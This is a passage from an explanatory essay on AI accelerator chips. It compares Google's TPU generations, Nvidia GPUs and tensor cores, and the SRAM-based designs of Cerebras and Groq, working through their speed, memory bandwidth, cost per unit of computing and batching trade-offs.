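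The most common objection is that the K80 was an old GPU by the time the results came out. Nvidia's newer P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak, whereas the K80 as Google ran it could do 2.8 trillion floating-point operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues reply that nobody could buy a P40 in early 2015. They add that they could have roughly tripled the TPU's speed by giving it the K80's type of memory.

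The TPU still has a lower power rating, at 75 watts against 250 for the P40, and about 6.5 times the peak operations per watt. This advantage is large but much smaller than the headline ratios, and nobody knows how much of its peak the P40 would have reached within the deadline. The 2017 figures are best read as a comparison of what Google could buy or build in 2015. They are weaker evidence of how far a specialised chip can stay ahead of GPUs, since Nvidia closed a good part of the gap within about two years.

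The CPU was also at a disadvantage because its programs mostly used floating-point numbers. When the team converted one network to 8-bit integers, the CPU ran it about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six networks would have cut the TPU's ratio from 41–83 to 12–24.

A bigger grid wouldn't have helped. LSTM1 multiplies 600 × 600 matrices, which the chip has to divide into blocks the size of its grid. The existing grid needs nine blocks and takes 18 microseconds. A 512 × 512 grid would need only four blocks, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Much of the larger grid would hold no useful weights.

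### From one chip to separate training and inference chips

The first TPU was badly suited to training. Nearly all training at the time used floating-point numbers, while the TPU's grid worked with integers and slowed to a quarter of its speed when both weights and inputs were 16-bit. The second generation, which Google announced in 2017, could also train networks.

Later TPUs also fixed the memory problem. The seventh generation, Ironwood, does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has 7.37 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Its peak speed is 50 times the first TPU's and its bandwidth is about 217 times, though the first TPU had unusually slow memory. In Nvidia's GPUs, peak speed grew faster than bandwidth between 2012 and 2022, as Ma and Patterson showed.

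In April 2026 Google introduced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had anticipated rising demand for inference several years earlier. The specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, and the last row follows from the roofline rule. HBM is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

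| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| HBM capacity (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| On-chip SRAM (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak speed | 1,930 | 1,174 |

The 8t and 8i differ less than their names suggest. The 8t does arithmetic 25% faster, and the 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth. For a single user of a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, reading the weights from memory would limit the 8i to about 246 tokens a second and the 8t to about 187. Vahdat acknowledges that both chips can do either job.

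The bigger difference is in SRAM. He writes that the 8i can keep a model's "active working set entirely on-chip", but a single chip can't do this for a long conversation. The 42.9-gigabyte key-value cache that Patel and Singh calculated for Llama 3 70B would fill the SRAM of 112 such chips. A cache a tenth that size would still need 11 or 12.

Google's claims for training should also be discounted somewhat. Vahdat writes that Google built the 8t to shorten the development of leading models "from months to weeks", and that a full system of 9,600 chips has nearly three times the computing performance of its predecessor, Ironwood. A threefold speed-up would at best cut a three-month training run to one month, and training is only part of development. The system's stated peak matches the 8t's speed with 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood's rating is for 8-bit numbers. If the 8t runs at half speed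 with 8-bit numbers, as is usual, each chip is only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood chip at the same precision.

In November 2026 Google announced two more versions without designing new silicon. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for work with very long contexts. The 8tx combines the training chip with an AMD processor for confidential work, mainly inference. Google can sell its training chip for inference, which is another sign that the split between training and inference chips is fairly mild.

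### How many TPUs there are, and who uses them

Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and arranges their manufacture, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses this unit for the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The average was 2.5 per chip, and a seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3, so the shipments probably included some eighth-generation chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that one of these, the 8i, had begun shipping by then.

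*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026, Ironwood supplied about 14% of the world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by Epoch AI's inference index. Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73%, though it had only half of the peak computing power.

Broadcom's chief executive told investors that the 8i performed comparably to Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, or better. The specifications don't support this chip for chip. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about five times the 8i's figure, and 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 2.6 times the 8i's. He may have been comparing whole systems or particular workloads.

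Google uses TPUs for its Gemini models. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* lists Apple, Meta and Anthropic among the outside customers for TPUs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an option to buy up to $150 billion worth of TPUs between 2028 and 2031. The trading firm Jump Trading trains models on thousands of TPUs but still mainly uses Nvidia chips for this work. Its technology chief says TPUs work very well for some of its tasks.

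Demand for individual versions is harder to judge. TradingCenter's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom* relays a report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that Google had cut its planned 2027 deliveries of the 8i by about a million chips, or 20%, while ordering more of the 8t. Google has not confirmed the report.

### Are TPUs cheaper?

Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on Google's sixth-generation TPU v6e bought 5.88 times as much peak computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The figure for Nvidia's GB300 was 2.33, so by this estimate the TPU provided about 2.5 times as much peak computing per dollar as the GB300.

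However, the two prices measure different things. Nvidia sells its GPUs, so Epoch AI uses the price that customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. Google did not sell the v6e, so Epoch AI uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners. If a seller keeps a share m of the price as gross margin (what is left after production costs), the production cost is (1 − m) times the price. The GB300's score at production cost would equal the TPU's if

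2.33 / (1 − m) = 5.88, so m = 1 − 2.33/5.88 ≈ 0.60

A margin of 60% would therefore account for the whole gap. Nvidia has reported company-wide gross margins of more than 70% in recent years. If the GB300's margin is 70%, its score at production cost is 7.8, well above the TPU's. The company-wide figure also covers networking equipment and other products, so the GB300's own margin may differ.

That calculation is too favorable to Nvidia, because the TPU's price already includes Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps half of what Google pays, the TPU's score at production cost rises to 11.8, or 1.5 times the GB300's.

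The price outside customers pay is a more direct test. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports that Broadcom was to sell Anthropic about 400,000 Ironwood chips for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Ironwood has 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so at that price its peak speed per dollar is 2.3 × 26,000 / 25,000 = 2.4 times the H100's.

| Comparison | TPU score | GB300 score | TPU relative to GB300 |
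|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cost for the v6e, Nvidia's sale price | 5.88 | 2.33 | 2.5 times |
| Google's cost for the v6e, GB300 at production cost (70% margin) | 5.88 | 7.8 | 0.76 times |
| Both at production cost (Broadcom's margin 50%, Nvidia's 70%) | 11.8 | 7.8 | 1.5 times |
| Sale prices, with Ironwood at $25,000 | 2.4 | 2.33 | about equal |

Most of the TPU's apparent advantage disappears at sale prices. The remaining advantage would be somewhat larger if the $10 billion also paid for racks and networking, since the GB300's price covers only the GPU module. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told The Straits Times that TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs and have competitive throughput. At equal throughput, a customer would get about 43% more work per dollar from TPUs.

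All these scores use peak speed, so the comparison could come out differently on a real workload. Still, Google's advantage seems to come largely from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, and only partly from lower manufacturing costs. Google does save money, though Epoch AI's figure leaves out the cost of designing the chip and writing its software. Some of the savings may also reach customers who never use a TPU. SemiAnalysis argues that customers benefit from adopting TPUs even before they turn one on, presumably because they can negotiate lower prices from Nvidia.

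### Did TPUs speed up Google's AI?

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mostly in TPUs. If owning cheap accelerators were decisive, Google should have pulled clearly ahead of laboratories that relied on GPUs.

TPUs contributed to some major AI advances but not others. AlphaGo, one of the best-known AI results of its decade, ran on TPUs. But Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer with models trained on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, even though Google had its own chips by then. OpenAI, which relied on Nvidia GPUs, released ChatGPT in 2022, several months before Google had a comparable public chatbot.

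A comparison like this provides little evidence. It covers only a handful of laboratories, which also differ in their staff, data, budgets and willingness to release products. Google's TPUs serve search users and cloud customers as well as researchers, so the company's total computing power is a poor measure of how much its researchers get. The two groups have also begun to overlap. Anthropic uses TPUs, and OpenAI plans to buy some, according to Bloomberg. A better test would follow one team before and after it changed chips, with its budget and methods held constant, but leading laboratories change all of these at once.

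At the prices Epoch AI gives, Google would have got about 40% as much peak computing if it had spent the same money on GB300 GPUs instead of TPU v6e chips. The difference for a whole data centre is smaller, because buildings, power and networking cost about the same either way. If GPUs made up half the cost of a data centre, replacing them with TPUs that provide the same peak computing would lower the total cost by about 30%, so the same budget would buy about 1.4 times as much computing.

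Google also benefits from designing its chips and models together. Vahdat writes that Google sized the 8i's SRAM for the key-value caches of reasoning models, and its chip designers use early versions of Gemini to catch bugs and save power. How much time this saves is unclear.

TPUs probably have a smaller effect on AI as a whole than on Google. Customers want more GPUs than Nvidia can supply, so TPUs give them another source of computing power. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for both Google and the other large cloud companies, and The Straits Times reports that Google is short of memory and manufacturing capacity. When those are scarce, some of the extra TPUs are made in place of other companies' accelerators.

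## Nvidia's GPUs and their matrix units

Nvidia added dedicated matrix units to a processor it already sold for graphics and scientific computing, whereas Google built a separate chip for neural networks. Nvidia now has over 90% of data-centre GPU sales, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of 102 Nvidia GPUs.

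### From graphics to neural networks

A GPU draws a frame of a video game by running the same short calculation for every pixel. The pixels hardly depend on one another, so the chip can have many simple arithmetic units, and one instruction can control a group of them. Matrix multiplication suits the same hardware because each score depends on one input and one pattern, not on the other scores.

Early GPUs had separate circuits for different graphics jobs. In 2006 Nvidia replaced them with identical programmable cores, and its CUDA software let people write non-graphics programs for these cores. AlexNet came six years later. Unlike Intel with ETANN, Nvidia already had paying customers when neural networks became popular.

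Nvidia then added hardware for neural networks in stages. Its 2016 generation, which includes the P100, introduced 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The first tensor cores, units that only multiply matrices, came a year later in the V100. Google developed the transformer without tensor cores, training the first models on P100s.

### What a tensor core does

A first-generation tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third. In pattern-matching terms, it scores four inputs against four patterns, each four numbers long, and adds the 16 scores to 16 running totals. Each score takes four multiply-adds, and the core does all 64 in one clock cycle. For patterns of 4,096 numbers, the GPU repeats this step 1,024 times, adding to the same totals.

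This saves energy in two ways. The GPU reads 48 numbers for the whole step, whereas 64 separate multiply-adds would read three each, or 192. It also fetches and decodes far fewer instructions. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023), puts the energy needed to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its data at 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic the instruction does. His figures are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values. The table assumes that his matrix instruction is the one that does 64 multiply-adds, which fits its energy use.

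| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total | Total per multiply-add (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 31.5 |
| Dot product of four numbers | 4 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 9.0 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 2.2 |

The matrix instruction cuts the energy per multiply-add by a factor of 14, so a dedicated chip has much less left to save. A GPU doing single multiply-adds uses 21 times as much energy as a chip with no overhead would, but a GPU using tensor cores uses only 1.3 times as much. These figures leave out the energy used by caches and DRAM, where a dedicated chip may still have an advantage.

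### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally calculates that the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose a thousandfold in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The sources of the gain multiply, so the table also gives each as a number of doublings, which can be added.

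| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Doublings | K20X to B200 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers | 16 times | 4.0 | 32 times | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions, including matrix multiplication | 12.5 times | 3.6 | 12.5 times | 3.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 1.0 | 2 times | 1.0 |
| Better transistors | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Larger chip area | – | – | 2 times | 1.0 |
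| Total | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 4,800 times | 12.2 |

Sparsity lets the tensor core skip zeros, so it can run twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Networks gain from this only if their developers can remove that many weights without harming the results. The larger chip area comes from joining two dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as manufacturers can make, into one GPU, which adds silicon without improving its quality.

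Lower precision, matrix instructions and sparsity are all forms of specialisation, since they do little for programs that need exact numbers or rarely multiply matrices. Dally credits them with a factor of 400 in the thousandfold gain up to the H100, and manufacturing with a factor of only 2.5. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the 400 differently, into factors of 4 for precision and 100 for architecture, but agrees on the 2.5 for manufacturing.

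That probably gives manufacturing too little credit. Engineers label manufacturing generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser generations. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit made at 5 nanometres takes up about a fifth of the area it needs at 16. Designers used much of the freed space for matrix units, so one could reasonably credit part of the tensor cores' gain to manufacturing.

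Epoch AI's hardware data give a more even split. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the K20X does 3.9 trillion operations a second and the H100 does 67 trillion, a 17-fold gain without tensor cores or shorter numbers. With 8-bit numbers and tensor cores, the H100 is another 30 times as fast, and sparsity doubles that again. The total gain is again about 1,000-fold, but specialisation now accounts for a factor of 60, or 5.9 of the ten doublings. Some of the 17-fold gain came from higher power use and better general design, so not all of it came from better manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that tensor cores and new number formats supplied about half of the overall improvement since their introduction.

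### How fast GPUs are improving

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025.

| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 |
| 16-bit speed, best GPU of each year | 69% | 1.32 |
| 16-bit speed, all GPUs | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed, all GPUs | 51% | 1.67 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.03 |
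| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.03 |

Speed per dollar, which matters most to a laboratory with a fixed budget, doubled about every two years. This figure is less certain than the others because the team found no reliable price for about a third of the GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates a much slower growth rate for 16-bit speed, 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. It covers chips from many makers and tracks ordinary cores and tensor cores separately, so its trend excludes the jump in speed from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool them because both take up the same limited space on the chip. Their rate better reflects the speed gains that buyers of Nvidia GPUs got over the whole period.

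The 69% annual improvement in each year's best GPU is a poorer guide to the future because it includes jumps that Nvidia can't repeat. The study uses 32-bit speed for GPUs from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, and attributes a roughly tenfold gain to 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. Without that gain, speed would have grown by about 48% a year and doubled every 1.75 years.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, depends even more on such jumps. In its 2024 version, Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. That figure compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200, and includes the B200's gain from skipping zeros, known as sparsity. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, the B200 is about 116 times as fast as the P100. The remaining factor of nine came from sparsity and shorter numbers, and the numbers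 can't get much shorter.

### How much of the gain reaches AI work

Networks usually speed up by less than the increase in peak speed. The A100 of 2020 has about 2.5 times the V100's peak tensor-core speed, but *Defying Moore* reports that it ran six standard networks only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. The gain was smallest for a recommendation system, which spends most of its time waiting for scattered pieces of data, and largest for speech recognition. Amdahl's law applies here again, because tensor cores speed up only the matrix multiplications.

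New number formats also take years to become widely used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found this delay by tracking the formats developers used to train notable models. Most training runs may therefore benefit from a GPU's new format only after the next generation of GPUs is on sale.

Dally reports that software updates alone made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a set of training benchmarks over two and a half years. A new competitor therefore has to match Nvidia's tuned software as well as its chip. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, includes libraries of ready-made routines for neural networks. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider CUDA ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents in efficiency, popularity and support from other software.

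AMD's experience suggests that this advantage is large. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU had 5.1 times the 16-bit speed of AMD's. AMD added its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's, with similar memory. Nvidia still remained dominant. Software is the most likely reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because supply, networking and real-world speed also affect what customers buy.

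Dally's figures also give a rough idea of how much GPUs contributed to larger models. The computation used to train leading models grew about ten-million-fold in 12 years. The H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, is about 250 times as fast as the K20X was in 32-bit. The remaining factor of about 40,000 came from using more chips, training for longer and keeping the chips busier. Measured in doublings, faster GPUs supplied about a third of the growth. They probably also contributed indirectly, because few companies would have paid for so many chips if each had remained as slow as a K20X.

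### Can a specialised chip at 12 nanometres match a GPU at 5?

If specialisation matters more than manufacturing, a specialised chip made with older technology should be able to keep up with a modern GPU. *Defying Moore* tests this with a design called Galileo, which exists only as a computer model. Galileo is programmable but omits several features that GPUs keep for other work, including large register files (storage next to the arithmetic units), hardware for managing thousands of threads, and 64-bit arithmetic.

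The study first estimates how much better manufacturing helps when the design stays the same. It divides a network's running time into three parts, depending on whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or waiting for individual pieces of data sets the pace. For a large language model, it assumes shares of 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast and leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. If the waiting part becomes 2.6 times as fast, then

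overall speed-up = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three manufacturing generations are traditionally expected to bring an eightfold gain. The actual gain is smaller mostly because of memory bandwidth, which would limit it to a factor of 3.8 even if everything else took no time.

The study then compares two versions of Galileo, both at 12 nanometres, with Nvidia's GPUs:

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
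|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing generation (nanometres) | 12 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Chip area (square millimetres) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Energy per operation (picojoules) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5 times | 1 | 1.4 times | 1 |
| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2 times | 1 | 1.1 times | 1 |

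At 12 nanometres, the A100's circuits would take up about 2,100 square millimetres, more than four times the G7's area, for almost the same peak speed. Part of this difference comes from clock speed, which is 2.4 gigahertz for Galileo in the model and 1.4 for the A100. At equal clock speeds, the A100 would need about 2.5 times the G7's area.

The case against the H100 is much weaker. The study uses a slower version of the H100. Epoch AI lists the fastest version at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 1.3 times as many as the version in the study, which could eliminate the G5's 10% lead in training. The G5 also loses to the H100 on training BERT, the test network most like today's language models, because the H100 automatically switches to 8-bit numbers there. The study notes that Galileo could do the same.

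The energy savings are uncertain too. The study puts the G5's work per unit of energy at 3.8 times the H100's for inference, yet it rates both chips at 350 watts. If both drew their rated power, the G5 would do only 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy, the same as its lead in speed. The G5 was also simulated, so unfinished software couldn't slow it down, whereas the GPU results come from real systems. *Defying Moore* makes a good case that specialisation can offset one or two manufacturing generations, but it doesn't establish that a 12-nanometre chip built today could beat Nvidia's best.

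### A dedicated unit inside a programmable chip

A GPU with tensor cores combines the main advantage of a dedicated chip, efficient matrix multiplication, with programmable cores for everything else. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer can run it on the programmable cores straight away, if slowly, while a dedicated chip may not run it at all. Thompson and Spanuth described the difficulty of selling enough specialised chips to recover the design cost. Nvidia avoids this problem because its matrix units come with a GPU that people already want.

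Dally describes dedicated accelerators as testbeds for future GPU cores. His group designs small experimental chips to find out which ideas work, and the useful ones can become part of a GPU. In Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, he says the result can be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators, but retain all the programmability of GPUs."

His group's test chip suggests that this goes too far. It does 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. The tenfold gap overstates how much extra energy a GPU uses because it is general-purpose, since the test chip used 4-bit numbers, half of its inputs were zeros, and it ran at a very low voltage, which saves energy but makes a chip slow. Even so, the chip's results and Galileo's suggest that a GPU uses perhaps two to four times as much energy as a good specialised design. A customer might accept that in return for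 mature software and the freedom to change models.

Nvidia is also making its GPUs less general. Their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has declined since. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is about 63 times as fast at it as Nvidia's. Speed can also fall in number formats used for AI. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 at 160 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, down from 4,500 trillion for the B200, although the Blackwell Ultra is faster than the B200 with 4-bit numbers.

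Tensor cores also do little to speed up decoding for a single user, because memory bandwidth limits it. In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the ratio of 16-bit computing speed to memory bandwidth has grown by about 32% a year. This leaves an opening for chips that keep the model in on-chip memory, including those of Groq, with which Nvidia later made a deal.

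## Cerebras and Groq: chips that hold the model in on-chip memory

Cerebras and Groq are American companies whose chips keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM instead of HBM. These chips can generate an answer for one user several times faster than a GPU. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that a very large model would fill dozens of Cerebras wafers or thousands of Groq chips. In 2026 OpenAI began to run models on Cerebras hardware, and Nvidia put a new version of Groq's chip into production.

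### The limit on writing speed

Because a chip must read all the weights again for every token it writes, its memory bandwidth limits its speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. Google's Ironwood TPU reads 7.37 terabytes a second, so it takes 9.5 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and can generate at most 105 tokens a second. This limit is the sloping part of the roofline, expressed in tokens per second. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the key-value cache of Llama 3 70B adds 42.9 gigabytes to each read, which lowers the limit to 65 tokens a second.

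Software can raise the limit somewhat. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Patel and Singh note that the speed-up depends on how many of these tokens the large model accepts. If each pass yields three tokens on average, Ironwood's limit rises from 105 to 315 tokens a second, before accounting for the time spent drafting.

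A mixture-of-experts model also reads less data per token, because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"). Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. Ironwood could run it at up to 571 tokens a second with 8-bit weights. But the chip still has to store all 46.7 billion weights, which is much harder with SRAM than with HBM.

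Several chips can also share the reading. If eight Ironwood chips each held an eighth of every layer, they could read their shares at the same time, raising the limit to about 840 tokens a second. But each chip would then have only part of each layer's result, so the chips would have to exchange results at every layer. Patel and Singh write that this communication can become the main limit on speed when many chips share a model.

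SRAM removes most of the wait for weights, but it makes the communication problem worse because each square millimetre of chip holds so little data. Cerebras deals with this by making one enormous chip, while Groq uses many small chips and plans their communication in advance.

### Cerebras: a whole wafer as one chip

Manufacturers normally print many chips on a round silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across, cut the wafer up, and throw away the faulty chips. Cerebras cuts one large square from the wafer and uses it as a single chip. The current version, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres, 57 times the area of an H100. It contains 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which the cores can read at a combined 21,000 terabytes a second.

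The idea is decades old. AI Central's *Cerebras* recounts that Gene Amdahl, the architect behind Amdahl's law, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a well-known attempt in the 1980s that collapsed. Manufacturing defects were the obstacle. If a process left one defect per 10 square centimetres, a round number for illustration, a chip the size of an H100 would have 0.8 defects on average, and about 44% of such chips would have none. The WSE-3 would average about 46 defects, and the chance of a perfect one would be roughly 1 in 10^20.

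Cerebras therefore designed the chip to work around faulty cores. If each of the 46 defects in this example disabled one core, the WSE-3 would lose 0.005% of its 900,000 cores.

Most of the WSE-3's bandwidth advantage over the H100 comes from the type of memory, and the rest from the chip's size. It has about 6,300 times the H100's memory bandwidth in total and 110 times as much per square millimetre. It can read its entire memory in 2.1 microseconds. If bandwidth were the only limit, a model that exactly filled this memory could generate more than 400,000 tokens a second for one user. Actual speeds are in the hundreds or low thousands, so other delays must be limiting them, probably including the time to pass results between cores and between wafers, and more bandwidth would help little.

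The WSE-3's weak point is its memory capacity. The weights alone take up two wafers for the 70-gigabyte model and 23 for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. One user's 42.9-gigabyte key-value cache would fill almost a whole wafer.

### Groq: many small chips on a fixed timetable

Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM and could read it at about 80 terabytes a second. Holding 70 gigabytes of weights takes 305 chips (70 / 0.23 = 304.3). Patel and Singh put an actual system for a 70-billion-weight model at about 576 chips in nine racks, which together hold 132 gigabytes. If the weights are 8-bit, they take up 70 gigabytes and leave about 62 for key-value caches and everything else.

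With so many chips, timing becomes a problem. A GPU schedules its thousands of threads while a program is running, and the time data takes to arrive depends on where it was stored. These variations hardly matter within one chip, but in a chain of hundreds, one late result delays every chip after it.

Groq avoids the variations by planning everything beforehand. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chips, fixes the clock cycle in which each operation happens and each number moves. If one chip finishes a result in cycle 1,000 and the link to the next takes 50 cycles, the compiler schedules the second chip to start in cycle 1,050. The chips don't need to send requests or confirmations. According to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform* (2026), the chip never stalls waiting for data missing from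 a cache, so the same calculation always takes the same time.

This works best when the calculation is the same for every input. Groq first designed the architecture for convolutional networks, which generally fit that description. A mixture-of-experts model fits it less well, because the choice of experts depends on the token and can't be determined when the model is compiled.

The table compares how quickly chips can read their own memory and how many chips it takes to hold a model. The Groq 3 is the version Nvidia now makes, and Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 GPU. The chip counts cover 8-bit weights only.

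| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Time to read the whole memory | Chips for 70 billion weights | Chips for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 24 milliseconds | 1 | 13 |
| Google Ironwood | 192 | 7.37 | 26 milliseconds | 1 | 6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 22 | 13 milliseconds | 1 | 4 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 | 80 | 2.9 microseconds | 305 | 4,348 |
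| Groq 3 | 0.5 | 150 | 3.3 microseconds | 140 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 2.1 microseconds | 2 | 23 |

### Why batching favours GPUs

Batching lets users share each reading of the weights, but it requires room for every user's key-value cache, and HBM has far more room than SRAM. An Ironwood chip holding the 70-gigabyte model has 122 gigabytes left. By Patel and Singh's figures, a user of Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache at a context of about 4,000 tokens, so the chip has room for 93 such users. The speeds below are upper limits calculated from bandwidth alone.

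| Users on one Ironwood chip | Context per user (tokens) | Data read per step (gigabytes) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 71 | 103 | 103 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 112 | 66 | 2,110 |
| 93 | 4,000 | 191 | 39 | 3,590 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 113 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 128,000 | 156 | 47 | 95 |

Serving 93 short conversations at once instead of one multiplies the chip's total output by 35, while each user's speed falls by about 60%. Long contexts remove most of this benefit, because the chip has room for only two users' caches, which make up more than half of the data it reads. Peake describes the same shift from waiting for weights to waiting for caches.

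The 576 first-generation Groq chips have room for about 48 users with short contexts. Patel and Singh estimate that each user gets about 300 tokens a second. If all 48 users got that speed, the system would generate 14,400 tokens a second, about as many as four Ironwood chips at their upper limit. Groq's chips are smaller and need no HBM, but 144 of them are unlikely to cost as little as one Ironwood.

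Energy use depends on batch size in the same way. Patel and Singh estimate 1 to 3 joules per token for Groq. Ironwood draws about 600 watts, which comes to 5.8 joules per token for one user at top speed and 0.17 joules with 93 users. The Ironwood figures are best cases and leave out the rest of the server. Even so, Groq probably uses less energy per token than a TPU or GPU serving one user, and considerably more than one serving a full batch.

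GPUs remain cheaper for most work because of batching. AI Central reports that in January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, conceded that SRAM designs can be "insanely fast" on some workloads, but argued that flexible GPUs make better economic sense in a data centre with many kinds of work. Huang was defending his own product, but batching does make GPUs cheaper when users can wait.

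### Measured speeds and company claims

Patel and Singh give a speed of 300 tokens a second for Groq's first chip, about ten times their figure for an H100. If each chip held a different set of layers, a token would pass through the chips in sequence, and only one chip at a time would be reading weights for that user. Reading 70 gigabytes of weights at one chip's 80 terabytes a second takes 0.875 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,140 tokens a second. At 300 tokens a second, such a system would spend roughly three-quarters of its time on something other than reading weights.

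Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that run them, has measured the newer Groq 3. According to The Geek's *NVIDIA запустила в полное производство Groq 3 LPX для ИИ-агентов*, which relays Nvidia's account of the test, a rack generated 3,400 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B and a context of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. At 8 bits each, the model's 31 billion weights take up 31 gigabytes, which a single Rubin GPU could read only about 710 times a second. The Groq rack was therefore nearly five times as fast as one Rubin could be without speculative decoding. However, Gemma takes up only a quarter of the rack's memory, and leading models are much larger.

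OpenAI's first product on Cerebras hardware was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model released in February 2026. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives its speed as over 1,000 tokens a second, reportedly about 15 times that of its predecessor. The same article lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 68 tokens a second, and at about 2.5 times that in a more expensive fast mode. Some of Codex-Spark's speed comes from its size, since a smaller model has fewer weights to read.

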